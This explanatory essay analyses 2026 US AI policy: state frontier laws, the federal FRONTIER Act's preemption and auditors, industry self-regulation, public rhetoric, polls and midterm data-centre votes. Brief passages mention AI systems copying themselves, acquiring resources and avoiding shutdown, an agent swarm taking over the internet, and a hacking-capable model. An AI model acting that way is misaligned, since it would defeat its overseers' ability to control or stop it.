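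A Utah bill helps test how much the White House cares about consistent AI rules and how much about their strictness. Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It used the familiar threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it would have added little variety to the rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". Fiefia, a Republican, was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June against a federal freeze on state AI laws.

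Safety advocates are also less committed to state regulation than their slogans suggest. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, accepts that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress sets a reasonable standard, but would reject a law that stopped states from going further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Most people on both sides prefer whichever level of government they expect to produce the rules they want. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, so some people may switch from favouring state rules to favouring federal ones, or the reverse.

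### The state laws and the federal bill

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, normally gives frontier developers 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, effective January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois followed with SB 315. All three laws rely heavily on disclosure, and none requires a licence to build a model.

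In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) reports that software trade groups supported the draft, while the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen criticised its block on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

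Seven weeks later, the two sponsors moved its safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with narrower preemption and stricter audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office sets out duties that increase with a developer's size, measured over three years.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
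| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed organisation for continuous independent assessment |

Several safety groups that had disliked the June draft praised the new bill. *What They're Saying*, a press release from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI calling it "meaningfully better" and cites Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling it the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. Sponsors choose favourable comments for their press releases, but Calvin and Bullock had objected to earlier bills, so their praise is further evidence that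 safety advocates mind a weak national rule much more than having a national rule at all. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations.

### What Section 9(b) would override

Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect children, set rules for their own agencies and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers.

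The bill's text leaves a gap in oversight of smaller models that the summary doesn't bring out (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). The federal duties begin at 10²⁶ operations, but Section 9(b) protects anyone who builds an AI model. So neither a state nor the federal government could use these rules to require a catastrophic-risk report from the developer of a smaller model. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so more dangerous models could fall into this gap as training becomes more efficient.

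The word "new" is also unclear. A company could argue that the clause overrides SB 53, and California could reply that a law already in force isn't new. Trahan's summary says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, but a judge might give more weight to the text.

The third weakness is that the bill could preempt state laws before their federal replacements are ready. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, and the independent assessments would start later still, but Section 9 does not delay the preemption. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the replacements are ready, which would be an easy fix.

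On November 19, after the elections, Trahan released a new summary that changed the clause to floor preemption. The possible arrangements differ in whether a state may be stricter or laxer than Congress.

| Type of preemption | Stricter state law | Weaker state law |
|---|---|---|
| Full, within the three areas (FRONTIER Act, July) | Overridden | Overridden |
| Floor (Trahan's revision, November) | Survives | Overridden |
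| Temporary, for laws on AI development (June draft) | Overridden for three years | Overridden for three years |
| None | Survives | Survives |

A federal floor gives safety advocates most of what they want, but someone has to decide whether a state law is stricter than the federal one. Suppose a state requires every developer to report incidents within 15 days, while federal law requires only frontier developers to report them, within 72 hours. The federal deadline is stricter, but the state law covers more developers. If courts compared the laws as a whole, they would have to choose one. If they compared them provision by provision, developers might have to follow a combination of rules that no legislature had passed. Congress could avoid years of litigation by specifying which comparison courts should use.

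The bill's prospects are uncertain. It went to the House Energy and Commerce and Science committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Saxena's (2026) *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined package. By December 1, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte because he hadn't agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues report that her version would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to help build its successors. She hadn't published the full text. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse and need reintroducing, and a Democratic Congress would then need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

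### Is one rulebook worth $600 billion?

One argument for uniform rules is that they would save the government money. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue. Wagener assumes that, without state laws, businesses would adopt AI faster, become more productive and pay more tax. The remaining $39 billion or so is about $4 billion a year. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figures depend on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

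The estimate depends heavily on those assumptions. Federal taxes take about 17% of American output, so an extra $561 billion in tax implies roughly $3.3 trillion in extra output, close to 1% of everything the country produces in a decade. State AI laws would have to slow adoption a great deal to reduce output by that much. If they slowed it half as much as Wagener assumes, and the extra revenue fell in proportion, the saving would be about $320 billion. If clear rules made hospitals and banks more willing to trust AI, the laws might raise revenue.

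The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, about 12%. Even counting only the enacted laws overstates the burden on any one company, since many state AI laws cover narrow subjects such as deepfakes. The $600 billion estimate also predates the FRONTIER Act, which would override state law in only three areas, so the bill's supporters can't claim anything close to the full amount for it.

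Conflicts between state laws strengthen the case for uniform rules. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, told a Washington panel in December that some state laws make online services verify users' ages while others restrict the information they would need to do it. A company may have no way to obey both. Laws that differ without conflicting are less of a burden. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's usual one, though it still has to file twice.

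Schruers's example concerns online safety, whereas frontier safety laws have so far mostly differed without contradicting one another. The FRONTIER Act would also do little about the age-verification problem, because it lets states keep their rules protecting minors. He is right that conflicting rules burden small businesses most, but state frontier laws put their main duties on very large developers. His argument therefore supports a national rule for everyday AI products more than one for frontier models, nearly the reverse of what the FRONTIER Act would do.

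### What states can learn by experiment

At the same panel, Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy". States can try different rules, and Congress can copy the ones that work. This has already happened to some extent. Analysts at the law firm DLA Piper, whom Hendrix cites, thought the June draft drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act shares California's compute threshold and New York's 72-hour deadline.

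States cannot serve as laboratories for laws against catastrophic AI risk, because developers sell the same models in every state. If California's SB 53 makes a model safer, Texans benefit as much as Californians, so comparing the two states would not show whether the law had prevented a disaster. States can still learn enough to improve a reporting law by checking whether companies file their reports, what the reports cost and whether officials learn anything useful from them, but they cannot measure how much the law improves safety.

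Having many authorities also means that a state can act if federal officials ignore a danger, which matters more when the danger changes quickly. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But a single badly drafted state law can affect the whole country, because a developer may find it easier to change its model for everyone than for one state.

Congress could keep part of this advantage under a single rule by letting many officials enforce it. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued in a document on the June draft that state attorneys general should share enforcement so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". The FRONTIER Act would let these officials receive developers' reports and sue for penalties. But while a suit by the US attorney general was under way, no state could file a suit over the same violation,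 and any state suit already filed would have to wait. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore delay the states by bringing a weak case.

### Who should check the developers?

A single national rule still needs an institution to apply it. The main proposals differ in who would set the standard and who could stop a dangerous model.

| Institution | Who sets the standard | Who could stop a model |
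|---|---|---|
| New expert agency | Its officials, under a law | The agency, usually with review by a court |
| Licensed auditors (FRONTIER Act) | Officials set minimum requirements and auditors propose methods | The commerce secretary |
| Industry self-regulator | Member companies | The self-regulator, if companies have to belong to it |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | Nobody under the accord itself |

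The main argument for a licensing agency like the one Altman requested is expertise. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center doubts that existing agencies have the skill or coordination to oversee AI, and thinks a more unified structure could better handle risks that cross cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Without one, federal oversight could also become a patchwork. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, while the FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to the Department of Commerce and bar other departments from acting on the same grounds unless a law expressly said otherwise. Lieu's bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that preceded the bill by days.

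The FRONTIER Act would create an expert office inside Commerce, led by an under secretary for AI security. But a politician, the commerce secretary, would appoint the under secretary and decide whether to block a model. The commerce secretary would have to consult the under secretary first, but would not need their agreement.

Under the bill, the secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges until a final order replaced it. The restrictions that suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted 18 days, so a similar suspension under the bill could begin and end without a judge reviewing the evidence. However, the secretary would have to identify an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, give the company a chance to fix the problem unless there was no time, hold a hearing if the company asked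 for one, and inform Congress within three days. These are much stronger protections than Anthropic received. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though an administration might still use export controls and give another reason.

#### Private auditors

The sponsors prefer private auditors for the detailed work, expecting them to be "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Commerce would license these independent verification organisations, and each very large developer would hire one and give it access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The auditor would report at least every six months. It could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored its warning about the problem.

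The auditor would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and no accepted method exists for calculating either. Schruers's complaint that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures is therefore fair, even though it comes from an industry that would welcome the delay. The bill also calls for checking whether a developer has followed its own safety plan, which an auditor could do much more reliably.

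The developer would also choose and pay its auditor, a conflict of interest that Fiefia says Utah's lawmakers are trying to avoid. There is good evidence that such conflicts distort audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell sharply, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show which mattered most, and factory emissions are far easier to measure than a frontier model's risks. But the result supports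 having a public body assign AI auditors too.

#### A FINRA for AI

Hassabis has proposed that the industry regulate itself through a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for brokerage firms, examines them and can fine or expel them. It is funded largely by fees from those firms. A similar body for AI could pay salaries that a government agency can't, hire people who understand frontier models and change its rules without waiting for Congress.

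Zuckerberg is more doubtful about collective restraint. In September 2026 he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, citing Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay shows that a company can hold back without orders from a shared body, but the reason for having such a body is that the least careful company may not.

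The critics' stronger objection is that FINRA works only because a public regulator oversees it. Federal law forces most brokers who deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Without the SEC, a reckless member could escape FINRA's rules by resigning.

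The SEC's supervision also helps protect FINRA from antitrust claims, a protection that rival AI developers would need if they agreed to limit their models. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so no single one can easily dominate it. A similar body for frontier AI developers might have only five or six important members, each paying a large share of the budget and knowing that a strict rule would hurt its rivals. The comparison supports having a private body under a public regulator, but gives little support to replacing the public regulator with self-regulation.

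#### The White House accord

No such regulator oversees the accord that Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). He later chose Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the SEC, to lead the government's work on superintelligence.

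The accord has two advantages over the bills in Congress. It already exists, and it covers companies that disagree about almost everything else. It could also help a later law by giving auditors practice and showing what access they need. But a company can stop complying when compliance becomes expensive, which is also when the public would most need it to continue. The accord also doesn't cover developers that never signed it.

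## How do the two sides argue in public, and what changes minds?

Fifteen days before signing the White House accord, President Trump wrote that the only control AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to TheWrap's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*. He was answering a week of warnings from inside the AI industry, which began when a researcher resigned from Anthropic. Most of the arguments in that exchange were familiar from 2023, and each can be sound or misleading.

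### Nuclear weapons, software and hammers

An analogy supports a conclusion only if the things compared share the feature the conclusion depends on. The 2023 extinction statement placed AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". This comparison reasonably describes how bad a disaster might be, but it doesn't show that nuclear controls would work on AI. Inspectors can search for enriched uranium because it is scarce and hard to make. Advanced chips are similar, but a model's weights aren't, so the analogy is more useful for controlling how companies train models than how people use them.

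In 2023, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge drew a different lesson from nuclear history, that frightening people about AI won't necessarily produce regulation, because fear can start a race as easily as restrain one. The United States built the bomb because it feared that the Nazis would build one first, and another fear later led governments to a non-proliferation treaty.

The same essay compares AI with software. It argues that if "the government had regulated the size of software programs" in the 1980s, only companies able to pay would have kept innovating. This shows how much innovation a size limit can prevent if the product turns out to be fairly safe. But no program of the 1980s could have helped someone make a biological weapon, so the comparison assumes that AI is fairly safe, which is the point in dispute. The nuclear analogy has the same fault when people use it to prove that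 AI is dangerous.

Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, also from 2023, illustrates the case for regulating use by imagining that somebody has just invented the hammer. Critics want every buyer to have a licence. The hammer industry wants to let anyone buy one and have the police deal with assaults, an approach that mostly works because most people use hammers to build things. Platformer calls the analogy "entirely too glib". A person with a hammer can hurt only a few people before the police arrive. The analogy supports punishing misuse afterwards if society can survive it, and advocates of central control doubt that society could survive the misuse of AI.

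### Experts who sign and experts who resign

After the resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that the people building AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity", as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports. Appealing to authority like this is reasonable when the audience can't check the facts. Few people can examine an unreleased model, and an employee who has done so knows something the public doesn't.

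Resignations are a biased sample, though. If a company has 5,000 employees and one in a thousand is alarmed enough to resign in public, readers will see five resignations and hear nothing from the other 4,995, whatever they think. Open letters have a similar problem, because the number of signatures is hard to interpret without knowing how many people declined to sign. Expertise can also be narrower than it appears, since a researcher may understand how a model behaves without knowing whether a federal agency could supervise it.

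Sceptics appeal to authority too, often by citing Andrew Ng or Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. The Algorithmic Bridge sides with both men but admits that they have interests in the debate, and that LeCun represented a company with a stake in open models. Disclosing an expert's interests in this way is better than presenting the expert as neutral.

### Fear and progress

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, said executives privately believed that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, who opposed emergency legislation, warned that losing the AI race to China would be "a threat to every single American". Both men appealed to fear, which is legitimate when the danger is real and the proposed action would reduce it. But neither remark shows how likely the harm is or how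 much the speaker's policy would help.

Some people who warn about AI have criticised the way others do it. In January, Amodei (2026) complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top". He wrote that they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and that this made a backlash inevitable. Angelo (2026) reports in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* that in April OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric while some of them faced personal attacks.

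Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* reports that by September Amodei was himself warning that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. His warning at least has a mechanism and a date, so people can compare it with what AI systems can do in September 2027, although "might" gives him some room if nothing has happened.

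The title of that article comes from Trump, who wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" in reply to the backlash against AI and data centres. An appeal to progress is legitimate when someone names a benefit and explains how a rule would delay it. Trump's image is misleading because it implies that any restriction would be fatal. Lehane made the opposite appeal in OpenAI's September essay, writing that "Safety does not stand in the way of progress". That is sometimes true, since people may refuse to use a technology they don't trust. But OpenAI also promises in the essay to slow or stop work it can't make safe, and in those cases safety would delay progress, at least for a time.

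### Who has to prove what

In about seven months, the US government moved from one extreme view of the burden of proof to nearly the opposite. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member, describes a leaked draft of an executive order that dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". By June 2026, officials were holding back models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The essay argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to show to get approval, so every request would be denied.

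Neither approach gives people a way to meet the burden of proof, because those who warn of a new danger can't cite past disasters and developers can't meet a standard that nobody has written. Placing the burden on one side is fair when that side has the relevant information and knows what it has to show. For example, a developer can test its own model for hacking ability more easily than the public can, but a critic of regulation can't easily prove that no model will ever be dangerous, which was Ng's complaint.

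The essay's author considers the concerns about catastrophe legitimate and regrets not having opposed the sceptics in the White House more forcefully.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Coxon announced his resignation on X on September 8, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He thought people at OpenAI might not fully grasp the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it but believed nobody else would act responsibly. He was hopeful about coordination between companies, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

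Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His unusually direct answer makes it harder to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee, though it doesn't show that extinction is likely.

The next day OpenAI published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, in which its policy chief, Lehane (2026), asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. He wanted the rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and said they should not entrench incumbents. He also endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, companion chatbots for young people, and checks on orders for synthetic genes. OpenAI had previously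 declined to support some of these bills, and said it changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities.

On September 12 Amodei published his call for slower development. Altman agreed and promised to give independent evaluators the access Amodei had proposed. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That is a large reservation, because the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, not a public release.

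Political replies followed within days. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance acknowledged there are "obviously risks to AI" but was suspicious of companies that begged for regulation. Townhall published a conservative commentary opposing new rules. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, wrote that the danger might be real but that readers should ask who benefits. On the left, The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* criticised the administration, and Noah wanted regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI had not designed.

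| Claim | Replies to the claim | Replies about motive or character |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies are racing and risking lives (Coxon) | Hubinger agreed; Townhall "set aside the apocalypse talk" | Sceptics suspect companies of warning about AI to make it seem all-powerful |
| The industry should slow down (Amodei) | Trump said the United States had to stay ahead of China | Trump said Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" |
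| Congress should pass binding rules (Lehane) | Johnson said rushed rules would lose the race to China; Townhall said they would shut out competitors | Vance said the companies' request felt like "a Trojan horse" |
| The rules can exempt small developers (Lehane) | Neither Townhall nor Kinzinger discussed an exemption | Kinzinger said the executives "have their other hand in your pocket" |
| The government already has enough power (Trump) | CBS News said it was unclear which powers he meant | The New Republic said technology billionaires had financed Vance's rise |

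The argument about competition is substantive because it is a prediction about what a rule would do. But Townhall and Kinzinger both warned about the burden on small companies without addressing the exemption that OpenAI had proposed days earlier. They could have argued that Congress might drop the exemption, or that officials would gradually extend the rules to smaller companies. Townhall also asked readers to imagine that AI would develop much as earlier technologies had. Regulation would do little good in that future, but Coxon and Amodei had disputed whether that future was likely.

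Kinzinger found the executives' sudden agreement suspicious: "Rivals don't agree that fast unless the deal is good for all of them." He may be right, but companies caught in a dangerous race would also welcome a deal that slowed everyone down. We would expect quick agreement under either explanation, so it can't help readers choose between them.

A company's record is better evidence of its sincerity than its motives are. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) compared OpenAI's April proposals with California's SB 1047. Both included audits and incident reporting, yet OpenAI had lobbied against the bill. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to a state making the rules, or to the bill's details. Its support for four state bills in September suggests it had since changed its mind about states making the rules. People can test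 its sincerity by watching whether it lobbies for those bills or quietly tries to weaken them.

The dispute did not split strictly by party. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Sanders both attended a September 15 assembly in Washington about making AI serve humans.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru say that warnings about extinction divert attention from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues break this argument into two steps. The first is the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and leads companies and politicians to concentrate on the future. The second is the claim that these effects keep people from dealing with present harms.

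Supporters of risk-driven regulation find the argument linking investment to worry about AI weak. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both the money and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Supporters also dispute the claim that executives dominate the discussion, because academics and campaigners signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk too.

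For *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential risks.

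This is good evidence against the claim that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more concern about extinction leaves less for everything else. But the experiments can't show what happens after years of headlines. The critics' argument is also partly about legislators, who have limited time for hearings and may have to choose between issues even if the public worries about both.

The evidence is mixed on whether concern about existential risk distracts governments from more immediate harms. Before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, some people feared that existential risk would dominate the discussions, but Platformer cites a Bloomberg report that participants in closed sessions mostly discussed nearer-term harms. At the summit, the physicist Max Tegmark said that people worried about extinction had realised they needed those worried about immediate harms as allies. In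 the same week, The Algorithmic Bridge complained that President Biden's executive order on AI covered autonomous agents and biological weapons but left out transparency about training data and specific rules on copyright. Those omissions are consistent with distraction, but technology companies also had commercial reasons to resist such rules.

### What changes minds?

Hoes and Gilardi show that a few headlines can raise concern. Changing the views of people who have already thought hard about AI is much harder. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

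The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point. They disagreed mostly about longer-term questions, such as how well society would adapt.

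Institutions moved further in 2026, usually after a specific event. Once its models had improved, OpenAI endorsed bills it had earlier declined to support. The White House began restricting models after Anthropic's Mythos showed how capable a model could be at hacking. Arguments can still matter, because people interpret new events using arguments they have already heard. An official who had never heard of catastrophic risk might have treated Mythos as an ordinary software problem.

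### What do people want when pollsters ask?

Gallup surveyed about 3,100 American adults in spring 2025 for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. The table paraphrases the survey questions.

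| Pollster | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
| Pew | Do you worry more that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Pew | How much confidence do you have in the government to regulate AI effectively? | 62% little or none |
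| Pew | How much confidence do you have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | 59% little or none |
| Future of Life Institute | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

Support for rules is broad, but these results don't show that people want a central licensing body. Gallup offered a choice between rules and speed, so someone who wants state laws, lawsuits or private audits would choose the same answer as someone who wants a federal licensing agency. The question also combines AI safety with data security, so some people may have been thinking about their personal information.

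Pew found that 58% of adults fear too little regulation and 62% have little confidence in the government's ability to regulate, so at least 20% must hold both views. Those people want more regulation but doubt the institution that would probably provide it. Gallup also found that 72% thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety, while only about half thought the government should. That preference is closer to the FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors than to a government office that tests models itself.

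When asked about a federal agency for AI, 56% of voters supported one in a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. But such an agency might only collect reports. Pollsters could test support better by asking whether officials should be able to block a model, telling respondents that this might delay useful products, and offering courts or independent auditors as alternatives. Without those details, advocates of central control can claim support for powers that nobody asked the public about, while their opponents can treat distrust of government as opposition to any rules.

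### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours light regulation, said it raised $125 million in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has been its biggest donor, according to Fortune (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The first figure is one group's income for a whole year and the second is a single donation, so the two are not directly comparable. Both sides also had months of campaigning ahead.

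Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores when he ran for Congress from New York. OpenAI now lists his RAISE Act among the state laws it has supported. The money Brockman gave the committee was his own, not OpenAI's, and a person can support a law without wanting its sponsor in Congress. Still, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI had reason to complain that the committee was attacking politicians for policies OpenAI had come to endorse.

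Spending figures can't show how many votes the money changed. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that voters rejected industry-backed candidates in November, but those candidates might have lost by more without the money. Donors also often spend the most on races they expect to be close.

### What the exit poll can show

In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major one, which together make up the 56% that commentators often cite. The poll supports a more modest conclusion than that of Lau and colleagues, who conclude that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI policy. Respondents could rate several issues as important, and AI came last of the five, far behind government corruption at 90% and the cost of living at 89%, according to Broadband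 Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026).

An exit poll is also an estimate. Edwards-Levy (2025), in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*, explains that CNN's poll combines interviews at polling places with thousands conducted before the election, and that pollsters later adjust the results to match the actual vote. A few points of error wouldn't change the ranking here. The question also combined AI with data centres, which matters more.

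Nazzaro and Frazin report that 76% of voters in the NBC poll would oppose a new data centre in their community. At least 20% of voters therefore opposed one without calling the issue a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed having one nearby but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. It also found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose local data centres, so the two issues are related but distinct.

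In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. Among opponents, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. The researchers still found a link between opposing data centres and planning to vote for a Democrat after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey can't show whether people chose a Democrat because of data centres or adopted the view of a candidate they already liked.

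Local ballots are better evidence of what voters wanted, because each was on a particular measure. There were 41 in ten states, and the industry lost all but one, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% of voters approved a ban on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. Such votes could slow AI development if enough towns copied them, but they keep the decision local. A voter could support Trenton's ban and still oppose a federal agency with power over AI models.
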